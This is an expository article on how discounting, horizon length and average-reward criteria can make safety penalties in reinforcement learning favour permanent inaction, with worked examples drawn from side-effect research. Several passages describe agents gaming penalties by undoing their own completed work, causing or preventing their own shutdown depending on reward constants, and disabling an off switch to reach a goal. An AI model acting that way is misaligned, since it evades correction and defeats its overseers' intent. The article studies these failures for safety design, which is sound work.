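# How horizon and discounting choices can make safety penalties favour permanent inaction

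## What are safety penalties, horizons and discount factors?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which an agent learns from numerical rewards how to act over a sequence of steps. The reward usually describes one task, such as carrying a box across a room, and leaves out nearly everything else people care about in that room. Designers who worry about what the agent might break often subtract a safety penalty from the task reward. The penalty grows with the side effects, risks or lost options the agent causes. The best policy depends on the sizes of the reward and the penalty, and on how the designer adds up rewards and penalties that fall at different times.

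When a safety penalty adds up over many steps, inaction can become the best policy. Suppose a task unavoidably leaves some small change in the world, and a designer applies a small penalty at every step for as long as the change lasts. An agent that looks ten steps ahead does the task, because the ten penalties add up to less than the reward. The designer then extends the horizon to thousands of steps, perhaps hoping that the agent will take more care over lasting damage. The task is as useful as before and the change as minor, but the penalties now add up to more than the reward, which arrives only once. Doing nothing for ever is therefore optimal under the objective that the designer wrote. The inaction threshold, the horizon at which this switch happens, lies somewhere between the two horizons and depends on the reward, the size of the penalty and the rule for weighing the future.

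### Decision processes, policies and returns

The usual model for such problems is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function p, a reward function r and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. At each step t = 0, 1, 2, … the agent observes the current state sₜ, takes an action aₜ and collects the reward r(sₜ, aₜ). The environment then moves to a next state sₜ₊₁ with probability p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ). The process is called "Markov" because these probabilities are assumed to depend only on the current state and action. A policy π is a rule that picks an action, or a probability for each action, in every state.

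Research on side effects adds a special action called the no-op. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) defines it as having the same effect as switching the agent off for one step. The inaction policy takes the no-op at every step.

To compare policies one needs a single number for a whole stream of rewards. The most common choice is the discounted return,

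G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where rₜ is the reward at step t and γᵗ is its weight. The value of a policy is its expected return, and an optimal policy has the highest value. Without the weights the sum may be infinite, as Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, point out, and two infinite totals give no ranking. Discounting removes that difficulty: if no reward is larger than 1, the return cannot exceed 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ). A rule that ranks policies by their infinite streams of reward is an optimality criterion. The discounted return supplies only one such rule, and the average, bias and Blackwell criteria rank policies without committing to a single γ.

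### Two readings of the discount factor

One can read γ as a time preference. At γ = 0.99, a reward one step later is worth one per cent less, much as money next year is worth less than money today. Dewanto and Gallagher note that (1−γ)/γ then acts as an interest rate, here about 1.01 per cent per step. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) traces this model to a 1937 paper by the economist Paul Samuelson.

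γ can also be interpreted as the probability that the process continues after each step. Suppose the process ends with probability 1−γ after every step for reasons outside the agent's control, such as somebody turning the robot off or an engine failing. The agent then reaches step t and collects its reward with probability γᵗ, so the expected undiscounted total is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, which is the discounted return. This equality requires the risk of ending to be constant. Dewanto and Gallagher warn that a fixed γ may misdescribe the risk when it depends on the state or on what the agent does.

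Two methods for limiting side effects build on this second reading. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, assume that a new, unknown task arrives with probability 1−γ at each step, and they reward the agent for still being able to do it in the world as the agent has left it. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, assume that the designer reveals the agent's true goal with fixed probability p at each step. They prove that, until then, it is optimal for the agent to maximise an adjusted reward with discount factor (1−p)γ. If γ is 0.99 and p is 0.01, this discount factor is 0.9801.

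The two readings lead to the same formula but justify it differently, and the difference matters for penalties. If discounting stands for random ending, the penalties for a broken vase stop when the robot stops, though the vase stays broken. A designer who cares about the vase itself has no obvious reason to count its loss as smaller because the robot may be off by then. Often neither reading fits. Dewanto and Gallagher call the discount factor "artificial" when γ is part of the solution method, imposed to keep sums finite, and no feature of the environment fixes its value. A number chosen for mathematical convenience can then determine whether the agent works or does nothing.

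The sum of all the weights, 1/(1−γ), is the effective horizon, which is roughly how many steps ahead matter to the agent. On the random-ending reading, it is also the expected number of steps before the end. It is 10 for γ = 0.9, 100 for γ = 0.99 and 1,000 for γ = 0.999, so a small change in γ can lengthen the horizon tenfold. Steps beyond the horizon still count. At γ = 0.99, the first 100 steps carry about 63 per cent of the total weight, and later steps carry the remaining 37 per cent. If rewards are no larger than 1, the return can reach 100, and it takes 459 steps before all later rewards together can change it by at most 1.

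If the risk of ending at each step is constant but unknown, the average weight on step t need not fall exponentially. Fedus and colleagues, following a 1998 result by Sozou, show that one natural form of uncertainty about this risk gives the hyperbolic weight 1/(1+kt), where k is a positive constant. These weights shrink so slowly that their sum is infinite, as with the harmonic series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …. An agent that discounts hyperbolically over an endless future therefore has no finite effective horizon in the sense of 1/(1−γ), even though it prefers earlier rewards.

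### Why designers use a penalty and not a ban

In the standard example of a side effect, from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a robot must move a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in its path. If the designer rewards only moving the box, the robot will probably knock the vase over. The designer could add a negative reward for breaking the vase, but the robot might also short out a socket or damage the walls, and nobody can be sure of listing every disruption in advance. Amodei and colleagues therefore consider a general penalty on "change to the environment".

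A penalty on irreversible change can allow exceptions that an outright ban would not. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate this in their 2018 paper by comparing the vase with an omelette. An agent that has to get from one point to another can walk round the vase in slightly more time, whereas an agent that has to make an omelette must break eggs. A constraint never to make the starting state unreachable would protect the vase, but it would also rule out the omelette, however large the reward for making it. A penalty can be large enough to outweigh the few steps saved by walking through the vase, yet smaller than the reward for the omelette.

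That reasoning works if the agent is penalised once, by a fixed amount, for breaking eggs. If it is penalised at every step while the eggs stay broken, the total penalty is larger for a far-sighted agent than for a short-sighted one.

In symbols, the agent receives at each step the penalised reward

r(sₜ, aₜ) − λ · d(sₜ, bₜ)

Here bₜ is the baseline state, to which the current state sₜ is compared; d measures how far the two differ; and λ, the penalty weight, sets how heavily a given difference is penalised. Krakovna and colleagues write the weight as β. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) write in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that this general form covers most proposals in the literature. They add that too low a λ may leave harmful side effects in place, while too high a λ stops the agent from making changes that its task requires.

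An earlier version, in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017), was already asymmetric by design. It subtracts a multiple μ of an impact measure R from a task utility u. Armstrong and Levinstein want u to have an upper bound, so that the system cannot accept a huge impact in exchange for a huge gain, but they put no bound on R. They discuss starting with a μ so large that the system does nothing, then lowering it until the system acts. They warn that a designer might spend a million steps in the "do nothing" range and then, with the next step, jump past the safe range into dangerous behaviour. In some settings there may be no safe range at all. Their measure covers the system's impact as a whole and is not applied repeatedly over time. When a penalty does recur, its total depends on the horizon as well as the weight. A longer horizon penalises a lasting change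 more times but leaves a one-time reward unchanged, which has much the same effect as increasing λ.

### What the agent's world is compared with

Three baselines recur in this work.

- The **starting-state baseline** is the state of the world when the agent began. In a changing world it makes the agent pay for changes that it did not cause, and so gives it a reason to prevent them, such as taking a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt before a customer can eat it.
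- The **inaction baseline** is the state that the world would now be in if the agent had taken the no-op from the beginning.
- The **stepwise inaction baseline** is the state that would have followed if the agent had acted as it did up to the previous step and then taken the no-op once.

The choice of baseline affects how often the agent is penalised. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, describe a robot that rescues a vase from disposal. The inaction baseline compares the outcome with what would have happened had the robot done nothing, in which case the vase would be gone. The robot therefore incurs a running penalty for a good deed, which lasts as long as the vase remains unbroken. The stepwise baseline is meant to penalise the rescue only once, when it happens, and it guarantees that inaction incurs no penalty. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value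 on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) adopts the stepwise baseline for the same two reasons.

Inaction can be unsafe even when its penalty is zero. Lindner and colleagues observe that an agent that stops acting while driving a car on a highway will probably crash. The zero penalty only sets a fixed baseline for every other policy to beat.

### The one-task example

A world with two states is enough to study the problem. In the untouched state, the agent can do the task or take the no-op. Doing the task gives a one-time reward of 10 and moves the world permanently to the changed state, where no further reward is available. The change is harmless, like the broken shells from the omelette, but it has d = 1, so with λ = 0.1 it incurs a penalty of 0.1 at every later step. The no-op in the untouched state gives no reward, incurs no penalty and leaves the task available at the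 next step. Nothing else changes, so the starting-state and inaction baselines are the same state.

| Policy | Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 | Every later step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do the task at once | 10 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Inaction policy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The timing of the penalty is a convention. Krakovna and colleagues apply it to the state that an action leads to, which would put the first penalty at step 0 and lower the upper row's return by exactly 0.1.

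In examples like this one, a good penalty must keep the total for harmless conduct below some fixed bound as the horizon grows. Capping the penalty at each step does not ensure this. If d never exceeds 1 and λ is 1, the total penalty for a lasting change can still reach 100 at γ = 0.99 and 1,000 at γ = 0.999.

The accumulated penalty must also differ between harmless and harmful conduct. Setting λ to zero keeps the total bounded but gives no protection. A nonzero penalty can also fail to distinguish between them. If it depends only on whether the agent can return to the starting state, then breaking an egg and setting the kitchen on fire receive the same penalty, as Krakovna and colleagues remark in the 2020 paper. The penalty then gives an agent that must break an egg no further reason to avoid setting the kitchen on fire.

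Krakovna and colleagues' 2018 experiments show the failure in a small grid world where a box blocks the way to a goal. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where the agent can never get it out, and a slightly longer route pushes it aside. Neither push allows an exact return to the starting state, so a measure of unreachability alone gives both the maximum penalty of 1. Agents with that measure took the harmful shortcut under all three baselines, while agents with a measure that averages the loss of access over all states behaved near-optimally.

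In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) grade an outcome by how far it falls from one reference value towards a second, much lower one. The first is the value that people would get with no agent deployed. The second is the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences. They add the second because, as they note, a robot that knocks over a vase falls below the first value, but the result is hardly a catastrophe.

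## When does a running penalty make doing nothing the best policy?

In the one-task example the inaction policy returns 0 at every horizon, so doing the task is better whenever its own return is above 0. Let R be the one-time reward and c the running penalty per step, which is the weight λ multiplied by the size d of the change. The calculation needs only a geometric series. If the first penalty falls at step 0, as in the convention of Krakovna and colleagues, doing the task at once returns

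R − c(1 + γ + γ² + …) = R − c/(1−γ)

This is positive only if γ is below 1 − c/R. With R = 10 and c = 0.1, the inaction threshold is 0.99.

| Discount factor | Effective horizon | Total penalty | Return from doing the task | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 1 | +9 | Do the task |
| 0.99 | 100 | 10 | 0 | Tie |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 100 | −90 | No-op for ever |

If the penalty starts one step later, the threshold is about 0.9901.

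For a discounting agent, putting the task off by k steps multiplies its return by γᵏ. Each step of delay therefore moves the return closer to 0, so the agent should act at once if the return is positive and never act if it is negative.

At the threshold, the effective horizon equals R/c, here 100 steps, which is the number of undiscounted penalties that add up to the reward. Without discounting, the break-even point is the same: acting at once over a fixed horizon of T steps returns 10 − 0.1T, which reaches 0 at T = 100. But if the task stays available, an agent that knows the end date can wait until the last step, collect 10 and incur the 0.1 penalty only once. The break-even at T = 100 only compares acting at once with never acting, and the best policy over a fixed horizon may be to wait.

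The agent chooses correctly given this penalty. If the change really harmed people by 0.1 per step forever, a far-sighted agent would be right to turn down a one-time benefit of 10. Inaction is a failure in the example because the change is harmless, but the designer has penalised it as if it were a permanent loss.

### What moves the threshold

The obvious fix is to lower λ. At λ = 0.01 the threshold for γ moves from 0.99 to 0.999, and at λ = 0.001 it moves to 0.9999. Each tenfold cut allows a tenfold longer horizon before inaction becomes the best policy, but as long as λ is above zero, some γ below 1 still makes it so. Lowering λ also weakens the protection against real damage. Suppose a harmful change is fifty times as large, with d = 50, and the agent has γ = 0.9. At λ = 0.1 the total penalty is 50 and the agent refuses a reward of 10, but at λ = 0.01 the total is only 5 and the agent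 accepts.

A weight that works in short trials may therefore fail in long ones. Krakovna and colleagues tuned their weight by trying eight values from 0.1 to 300 and keeping the best. The reward in their tasks was 50, and in one environment the episode lasted 20 steps. Suppose an agent in a task like that left a permanent change with d = 1. Over 20 undiscounted steps, the reward would exceed the total penalty at weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 1, but not at 3 or above. Over 1,000 steps, the penalty would exceed the reward at all eight weights, since even the smallest would give a total of 100.

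The threshold also depends on how long the change lasts. If the change in the one-task example fades after 50 steps, the total penalty cannot exceed 5, so the agent should do the task at every γ. It should also do the task at every γ if the change lasts any other number of steps below 100. Uncertainty about whether the change will occur raises the threshold but doesn't remove it. If acting leaves the permanent change only half the time, the expected running penalty is 0.05 and the threshold is 0.995.

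An agent that can reverse the change can limit the penalty by collecting 10, incurring the 0.1 penalty once and then restoring the baseline. This returns 9.9 at every γ if the reversal adds no further penalty. Krakovna and colleagues observed this behaviour in a grid world where the task is to take a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. With the inaction baseline, some agents took the vase off, collected the reward and put the vase back on the belt. A running penalty can therefore lead an agent to undo its own useful work when the change is reversible, or to refuse the work when the change is permanent.

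### One-off and recurring rewards and penalties

The threshold arises because the reward comes once, while the penalty recurs at every step. To compare other timings, suppose a reward is either 10 once or 0.2 per step, and a penalty is either 50 once, for a serious accident, or 0.1 per step, for the harmless lasting change. The returns below are calculated using the same geometric series.

| Reward | Penalty | Return from acting | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
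|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 once | 50 once | 10 − 50 | −40 | −40 | −40 |
| 10 once | 0.1 per step | 10 − 0.1/(1−γ) | +9 | 0 | −90 |
| 0.2 per step | 50 once | 0.2/(1−γ) − 50 | −48 | −30 | +150 |
| 0.2 per step | 0.1 per step | 0.1/(1−γ) | +1 | +10 | +100 |

The horizon does not affect the choice when the reward and the penalty have the same timing. If both are one-off, the difference between them is the same at every γ. If both recur at each step, discounting multiplies both by 1/(1−γ), so the agent acts if the reward per step is larger than the penalty per step.

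A recurring reward set against a one-off penalty produces the opposite failure. With a reward of 0.2 per step and a penalty of 50 for the serious accident, an agent with γ = 0.9 avoids the accident, but an agent with γ = 0.999 causes it because its discounted rewards add up to 200. The switch comes at γ = 1 − 0.2/50 = 0.996. Raising the penalty to 5,000 only moves the switch to 0.99996, and a steady reward outweighs any fixed one-off penalty when γ is close enough to 1.

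One proposed way to stop agents from undoing their own work is to reward them in every state where the task is complete, rather than only once. Lindner and colleagues object that a reward high enough to stop the undoing may also be high enough to make the agent ignore side effects in those states. They add that the agent would have a new reason to prevent its own shutdown, because it keeps receiving the reward after finishing.

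*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) raises a similar objection to treating broken norms as deductions from reward. If the reward has no upper bound, the agent may find a violation that earns more than the deduction takes away. Limiting the reward per step doesn't rule this out, because rewards of at most 0.2 per step can still add up to 200 at γ = 0.999. The upper limit that Armstrong and Levinstein want on the task utility therefore has to apply to the whole sum.

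### A stream of tasks

A real agent seldom has only one task, and it might seem that a steady supply of work would make the reward recur and so remove the threshold. It does not if each task leaves its own permanent change. Suppose a new task arrives at every step, pays 10 and adds another change with a running penalty of 0.1. The penalties add up, so the agent can judge each task separately, and each is worth 10 − 0.1/(1−γ) at the moment of acting. Doing all of them returns

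[10 − 0.1/(1−γ)] / (1−γ)

which is +90 at γ = 0.9, 0 at γ = 0.99 and −90,000 at γ = 0.999. The threshold is the same as for a single task, and the loss beyond it is much larger. By the hundredth task the agent is paying 10 per step for its past work, as much as it earns from each new task.

With a fixed end date, the same agent works only near the end. Over 1,000 undiscounted steps, a task done with k steps left, counting the current one, is worth 10 − 0.1k. The agent therefore gains nothing from working during the first 901 steps, and it does every task that arrives in the last 99. Its total return is 495, whereas doing all 1,000 tasks would return −40,050.

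Whether the penalty for continued work grows over time or stays constant can depend on how the penalty is defined. Lindner and colleagues describe an AI system that runs a chemical plant, with a reward proportional to the production rate and a penalty on the mass of waste released, compared with an idle plant. If the designer penalises only the waste released at the current step, the reward and penalty are both constant, so the horizon doesn't affect whether the plant runs. If the designer penalises all the waste accumulated in the environment, each day of production adds to the penalty on every later day, so a far-sighted system would keep the plant shut.

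The result for streams assumes that the total penalty per step can grow without limit, but many measures of change have a maximum. If this total is capped at 1, an agent that does every task receives a reward of 10 and a penalty of at most 1 per step, so working is better than inaction at every horizon. But the penalty reaches its maximum after ten changes, and further changes, including harmful ones, add nothing to it. The unreachability measure reaches its maximum sooner, at the first irreversible change.

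### Switching off as a form of inaction

So far we have simplified by treating inaction as worth 0. In a grid-world example from Marklund and colleagues, the value of the world with no agent, which they call the baseline value, is about 7.8 at γ = 0.9. About 4.1 of this comes from the world staying as good as it was at the start, and about 3.7 from improvements that people go on making. The 4.1 is a constant 0.41 per step over an effective horizon of 10, so at γ = 0.99, where the effective horizon is 100, it would be about 41. The baseline value does not change the threshold for a harmless task, because people receive the same stream of value whether or not the agent does the task, so the same amount is added to both returns.

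Adding a constant b to every reward doesn't change the ranking of policies that run for the same number of steps. If they run forever, each return rises by b/(1−γ), where γ is the discount factor. A policy that switches the agent off stops receiving b at that point, so adding b can change how it ranks against policies that keep running.

Suppose that an agent loses 0.1 reward for every step it stays on, whatever it does, and that being off is worth 0. Idling then has a return of −1 at γ = 0.9, −10 at γ = 0.99 and −100 at γ = 0.999. Unless some task yields enough reward to offset the penalty, the agent prefers to be off at every horizon. If the designer now adds 0.2 to every reward the agent receives while it is on, without changing the tasks or their side effects, the returns from idling become +1, +10 and +100, and the agent prefers to stay on.

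A safety penalty can create an unavoidable loss of this kind. In a changing world, the starting state used as the baseline may soon become permanently unreachable. In Krakovna and colleagues' conveyor-belt sushi restaurant, for example, the unreachability penalty stays at its maximum of 1 whatever the agent does. The agent would then have a reason to switch itself off, provided that doing so ended the penalty. Penalties measured against a no-op avoid this problem because doing nothing incurs no penalty.

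An off switch also lets the agent avoid further penalties in the one-task example. It can do the task, incur a penalty of 0.1 and switch itself off, for a return of 9.9 at every γ. There is then no threshold of γ beyond which inaction is best, but the penalty no longer protects against harmful changes, because they would persist after the agent switched itself off and the penalty stopped.

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, proved a general version of the result about constants. They studied AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent, and a variant that knows its true environment. They define death as the agent receiving no more observations and taking no more actions, and show that a value-maximising agent treats death exactly like a permanent state with reward 0. If all rewards are bounded and non-negative, the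 variant therefore avoids any action that brings certain death, as long as some other action has a nonzero value. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available. Shifting the reward range from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 0 turns death from the worst possible outcome into the best.

Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a safety device, because an agent that received them would destroy itself once it could, instead of continuing to improve itself. They acknowledge that such an agent would itself be a safety risk. They also caution that their agents are incomputable, so real systems may behave differently.

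The effect also occurs in agents that are not ideal. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, found it in imitation learning, where an agent learns a reward from an expert's demonstrations. Common methods implicitly assign zero reward to everything after an episode ends. When the learned step rewards were mostly negative, as they often were early in training, agents tended to end episodes early instead of imitating the expert. If rewards are always positive, an agent can earn more reward by circling near the goal than by reaching it.

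Kostrikov and colleagues work this out for a two-step route where the agent can go back after the first step and repeat it before finishing. At γ = 0.99, the direct route is better only if the reward for the final step is about 50 times the reward for the first. The same formula gives a ratio of about 5 at γ = 0.9 and about 500 at γ = 0.999, so a longer horizon means finishing needs a larger reward to be the better choice. They address this by learning an explicit reward for the state after the end, so its value no longer defaults to 0.

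*DERAIL* (2020), a set of test environments for such methods, illustrates this with three states. The agent can alternate between two of them until time runs out or move to the third and end the episode. If every step gives a reward of +1, it should keep alternating, and if every step gives −1, it should end the episode at once. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) reports a related problem in balancing a simulated pendulum. When every step was penalised, ending the episode early became a false optimum. Adding an "alive bonus", a constant reward for every step survived, removed this false optimum. The bonus is the added constant from the calculation above, and if it is too large, the agent will prefer continuing to finishing.

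*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) discusses a theorem with the same two-sided result, by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, about agents that can influence whether somebody presses their shutdown button. Under certain assumptions about its preferences, an agent will prevent the press if it expects to do better with the button unpressed, and cause the press if it expects to do better with the button pressed. An agent that can't avoid a running penalty expects to do better with the button pressed, so it will cause the press.

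Subtracting a penalty at every step lowers every reward except the 0 for being off, so an agent will prefer to shut down if the unavoidable part of the penalty exceeds what it can earn. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) reviews a formal result in which "most" reward functions rank shutdown below the alternatives, so only a very particular reward function makes an agent shut down. This doesn't show that such agents will be rare in practice, because "most" refers to the whole range of possible reward functions, and designers do not pick from that range at random.

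### When the agent refuses to finish

A penalty can also keep an agent switched on and idle. Attainable utility preservation, for example, penalises an action for changing how well the agent could pursue a set of auxiliary goals. Turner and colleagues tested it in grid worlds where reaching a goal cell gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. The agent can't pursue anything after the episode ends, so its value for every auxiliary goal drops to 0. Before scaling, the penalty for the final move is therefore the agent's total ability to pursue those goals. The method divides this penalty by the same total, which gives 1, and then multiplies it by λ, so the net reward for reaching the goal is 1 − λ.

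The final move is worth 1 − λ, where λ is the penalty weight. At the default weight of 0.67, the move is worth 0.33 and the agent makes it. At a weight of 1.5, it would be worth −0.5, so the agent would do better to take the no-op, which incurs no penalty, until the episode ends after 20 steps. Whenever λ is above 1, the agent never ends the episode by reaching the goal. The discount factor does not change the sign of 1 − λ, so a shorter horizon would not help.

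One of the tests shows that there may be no penalty weight λ that is both safe and useful. In this test, the agent can reach the goal only by disabling its off switch, so it should leave the switch alone and not finish. The model-free version of the method left the switch alone only when λ was above 1. At those weights, it also fails to reach the goal in environments where finishing is harmless.

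### Causes of inaction that have nothing to do with the horizon

Setting γ to 0 shows whether the horizon is causing the inaction. The agent then considers only the current step, and acting returns R − λd. In the one-task example this is 9.9, so the agent acts, which means its inaction at γ = 0.999 comes from the horizon. If λd is larger than R, the agent does nothing even at γ = 0, and the horizon is not the cause. In the extreme case, there is no task reward at all. Agents trained on a penalty alone in *RLVP* (2026) completed no tasks in any run.

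Chaotic environments are a harder cause to fix, because they make d large for almost every action. Lindner and colleagues point out that where small disturbances grow, as in the weather, the world after any ordinary movement can differ greatly from the world after a no-op. The penalty for crossing a room may then be as high as the penalty for serious damage, so a λ large enough to prevent the damage also stops the agent from moving. Better prediction makes the problem worse, because the agent foresees more of the differences its actions will make. Limiting its predictions doesn't solve this, because it needs them to avoid real side effects.

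Armstrong and Levinstein give the example of an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. The voter has apricots instead of biscuits, votes for Alice instead of Bob, and Alice wins. They argue that this should not count as a large impact, since many minor events could have swung such a close election. They propose asking which changes could have been predicted beforehand, and describing the world by broad variables rather than the position of every particle. Lindner and colleagues think using broad variables is only a partial solution, because chaos also affects broad variables such as the weather.

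A badly chosen penalty weight λ can also cause inaction. Suppose the agent in the one-task example can also do the job carelessly, which earns a reward of 10.5 but causes a harmful permanent change with a measured size of d = 1.2. The careful method then has the highest return only when λ lies between 2.5(1−γ) and 10(1−γ). Above that range the agent does nothing, and below it the agent does the job carelessly. At γ = 0.99 the range runs from 0.025 to 0.1. A designer who starts at λ = 1.02 and lowers it by 0.1 at a time will see inaction down to 0.12 and then careless work at 0.02.

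Armstrong and Levinstein warned about this jump, and Lindner and colleagues note that other common ways of tuning λ can cause it too. The width of the range depends mainly on how well the measure separates harm from harmless change. If the careless method had d = 5, the range at γ = 0.99 would start at 0.00125 and the search would land inside it. If both methods had the same d, no weight would make the agent careful. The result can be even worse in their chemical plant example, because a reaction that releases little waste may release mostly toxic waste, and a penalty on the mass of waste then favours the harmful method.

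The range of λ depends on the horizon. It runs from 0.25 to 1 at γ = 0.9 and from 0.0025 to 0.01 at γ = 0.999, so a weight from the middle of one range falls outside the other. A designer who tunes λ and later lengthens the horizon has to retune λ.

There may also be no safe range of weights because, as Armstrong and Levinstein note, the mere news that the system has done something might affect economic policy or the future development of AI. If the system can foresee such effects, every action has a large impact and no weight allows a small one. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) adjust the weight during deployment, raising it after a harmful outcome and lowering it after safe ones. They prove that above some weight their agent always takes the baseline action.

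All these comparisons assume that doing nothing is harmless, which is false in a moving car. Krakovna and colleagues point out that an agent driving a car would not be penalised for spilling coffee in it, because if the agent did nothing, the car would crash and the coffee would spill anyway. A running penalty with the inaction baseline could have a worse effect. The car crashes early in the baseline, so every later step of safe driving differs from it. If the measure counts all differences and not only losses, the agent is penalised at each of those steps, and over a long enough horizon crashing scores better than a safe journey that earns a single reward on arrival.

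Lindner and colleagues suggest replacing the no-op in such cases with a policy that experts know to be safe, but note that designing one takes time and is not always feasible. Marklund and colleagues take their baseline value from a world without the agent, where a person may still be driving the car.

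## What happens when the future counts as much as the present?

If γ is artificial and determines whether the agent works or does nothing for ever, a designer may want to drop it and give every step the same weight. Mathematicians have found several ways to do this since the 1960s. But under all of them, the agent in the one-task example does nothing, however large the one-time reward and however small the penalty weight λ, as long as λ is above zero.

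### Totals, averages and biases

Replacing the discounted return with the plain total gives no way to rank options whose totals are infinite. Doing the task has a total of minus infinity, and so does a disaster that incurs a penalty of 5 per step. Dewanto and Gallagher also do not allow a comparison between an infinite total and a finite one, such as the 0 from inaction. A total can also fail to exist without growing large, as with the rewards +1, −1, +1, −1, …, whose running total alternates between 1 and 0 forever.

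The first repair, which Dewanto and Gallagher trace to Ronald Howard's work in 1960, divides the total by the number of steps. The result is the gain:

g = limit of (1/T) · E[r₀ + r₁ + … + r_T₋₁] as T grows

Doing the task at once averages 10/T − 0.1 over T steps, which approaches a gain of −0.1 as T grows. Inaction has a gain of 0, so it is better under the average criterion. The disaster has a gain of −5, so the criterion at least separates it from the harmless change.

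In a finite decision process, every stationary policy (one that applies the same rule at every step) has a gain, but other policies may not. Grand-Clément, Petrik and Vieille (2023) point out in *Beyond discounted returns* that an agent with two actions, which pay 0 and 1, can mix them so that its average reward never converges. If it earns 1 for one step, 0 for two, 1 for four, 0 for eight and so on, its average swings between about 1/3 and 2/3 for ever.

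The gain always lies between the smallest and the largest reward per step, so the average criterion bounds the penalty. The harmless change contributes −0.1 to the gain, whereas its discounted total penalty at γ = 0.999 was 100. But dividing by T also shrinks the one-time reward of 10 to zero as T grows, and it would do the same to a reward of ten million. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023) note in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* that, in general, the average return ignores any reward the agent collects in finite time.

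The bias recovers some of what the average throws away. It adds up the differences between each reward and the gain:

b = E[(r₀ − g) + (r₁ − g) + (r₂ − g) + …]

If the first penalty falls at step 0, doing the task yields 9.9 at that step, 10 above the gain of −0.1. Every later reward equals the gain, so the bias is 10. For streams whose running totals oscillate, *Towards Blackwell Optimality* (Boone and Tuynman, 2025) defines the bias as the long-run average of those totals. For example, the stream +1, −1, +1, −1, … has gain 0 and bias 1/2.

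The bias criterion compares biases only among the policies with the highest gain. In the one-task example, doing the task does not have the highest gain, so the bias of 10 is not considered.

How well the average criterion identifies the best policies depends on the environment. Dewanto and Gallagher note that if the agent keeps returning to every state under every policy, a policy with the highest gain is also Blackwell optimal, so the average is enough. At the other extreme, in tasks that end in a final state with no further rewards, every policy has a gain of 0. The average criterion then cannot distinguish between policies, and the bias is the undiscounted total reward. The one-task example lies between these cases because the agent leaves the untouched state permanently but the penalty continues.

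### The expansion in gain and bias

One formula connects these quantities to the discounted return. For a stationary policy in a finite decision process,

V = g/(1−γ) + b + e(γ)

where V is the discounted return and the remainder e(γ) vanishes as γ approaches 1. Dewanto and Gallagher credit the formula to a 1962 paper by David Blackwell. To see where it comes from, write each reward as g plus a difference from g. The discounted sum of the constant g is g/(1−γ), and the discounted sum of the differences approaches b as γ approaches 1. In the one-task example V = 10 − 0.1/(1−γ), so the gain is −0.1, the bias is 10 and the remainder is exactly 0.

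Subtracting the returns of two policies gives

V − V′ = (g − g′)/(1−γ) + (b − b′) + a remainder that vanishes

If the gains differ, the first term grows without limit as γ approaches 1, while the others stay bounded. So for γ close enough to 1, the policy with the higher gain has the higher return. The biases determine which return is higher only when the gains are equal.

A running penalty lowers the gain (the average reward per step), whereas a one-off reward affects only the bias (the total deviation from that average). In the limit, no one-off reward can therefore offset a running penalty. If completing a task earns a million points but causes a lasting change penalised by a millionth of a point per step, the gain is negative, so every criterion that compares gain before bias favours inaction.

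Boone and Tuynman give an example of how abruptly the best policy can change. One policy earns 2 per step in the long run and has higher immediate rewards. Another earns 2 + θ per step in the long run, where θ is an unknown number near 0. If θ is even slightly above 0, the second policy is optimal. If θ is exactly 0, the long-run rewards tie and the first policy is optimal because of its higher immediate rewards, but no statistical test can establish that θ is exactly 0.

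They nevertheless construct a learning algorithm whose probability of recommending a wrong policy tends to 0. It treats nearly equal gains as equal and narrows the tolerance as data come in. But an algorithm often cannot stop after finite time with a guarantee that its answer is right. They prove that such a guarantee is possible only if a single policy satisfies the optimality equations for gain and bias together. Their theorems assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, which excludes the one-task example, where the change is permanent, but the same jump occurs there. If the measured change d is exactly 0, the gains tie and the bias of 10 favours doing the task, but if a small flaw in the measure makes d 0.0001, inaction has the higher gain.

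### Veinott's criteria, Blackwell optimality and overtaking

Gain and bias can both tie. In 1969 Arthur Veinott defined a family of criteria that break such ties one after another. A policy π\* is n-discount optimal, for n = −1, 0, 1, …, if for every other policy π

limit of [V(π\*) − V(π)] / (1−γ)ⁿ as γ approaches 1 is at least 0

At n = −1 the test multiplies the difference in returns by 1−γ, which leaves only the difference in gain. At n = 0 it also compares bias. At n = 1 it divides the difference in returns by 1−γ, which magnifies differences that shrink in proportion to 1−γ, mostly differences in timing. Dewanto and Gallagher give an example in which two policies each collect 2 in total, after which all rewards stop, yet only one of them is optimal at n = 1. Suppose one policy receives 2 at once and the other receives 1 now and 1 at the next step. Their returns are 2 and 1 + γ, which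 differ by 1−γ. This difference vanishes at n = 0, but dividing it by 1−γ gives 1, so the first policy is better at n = 1.

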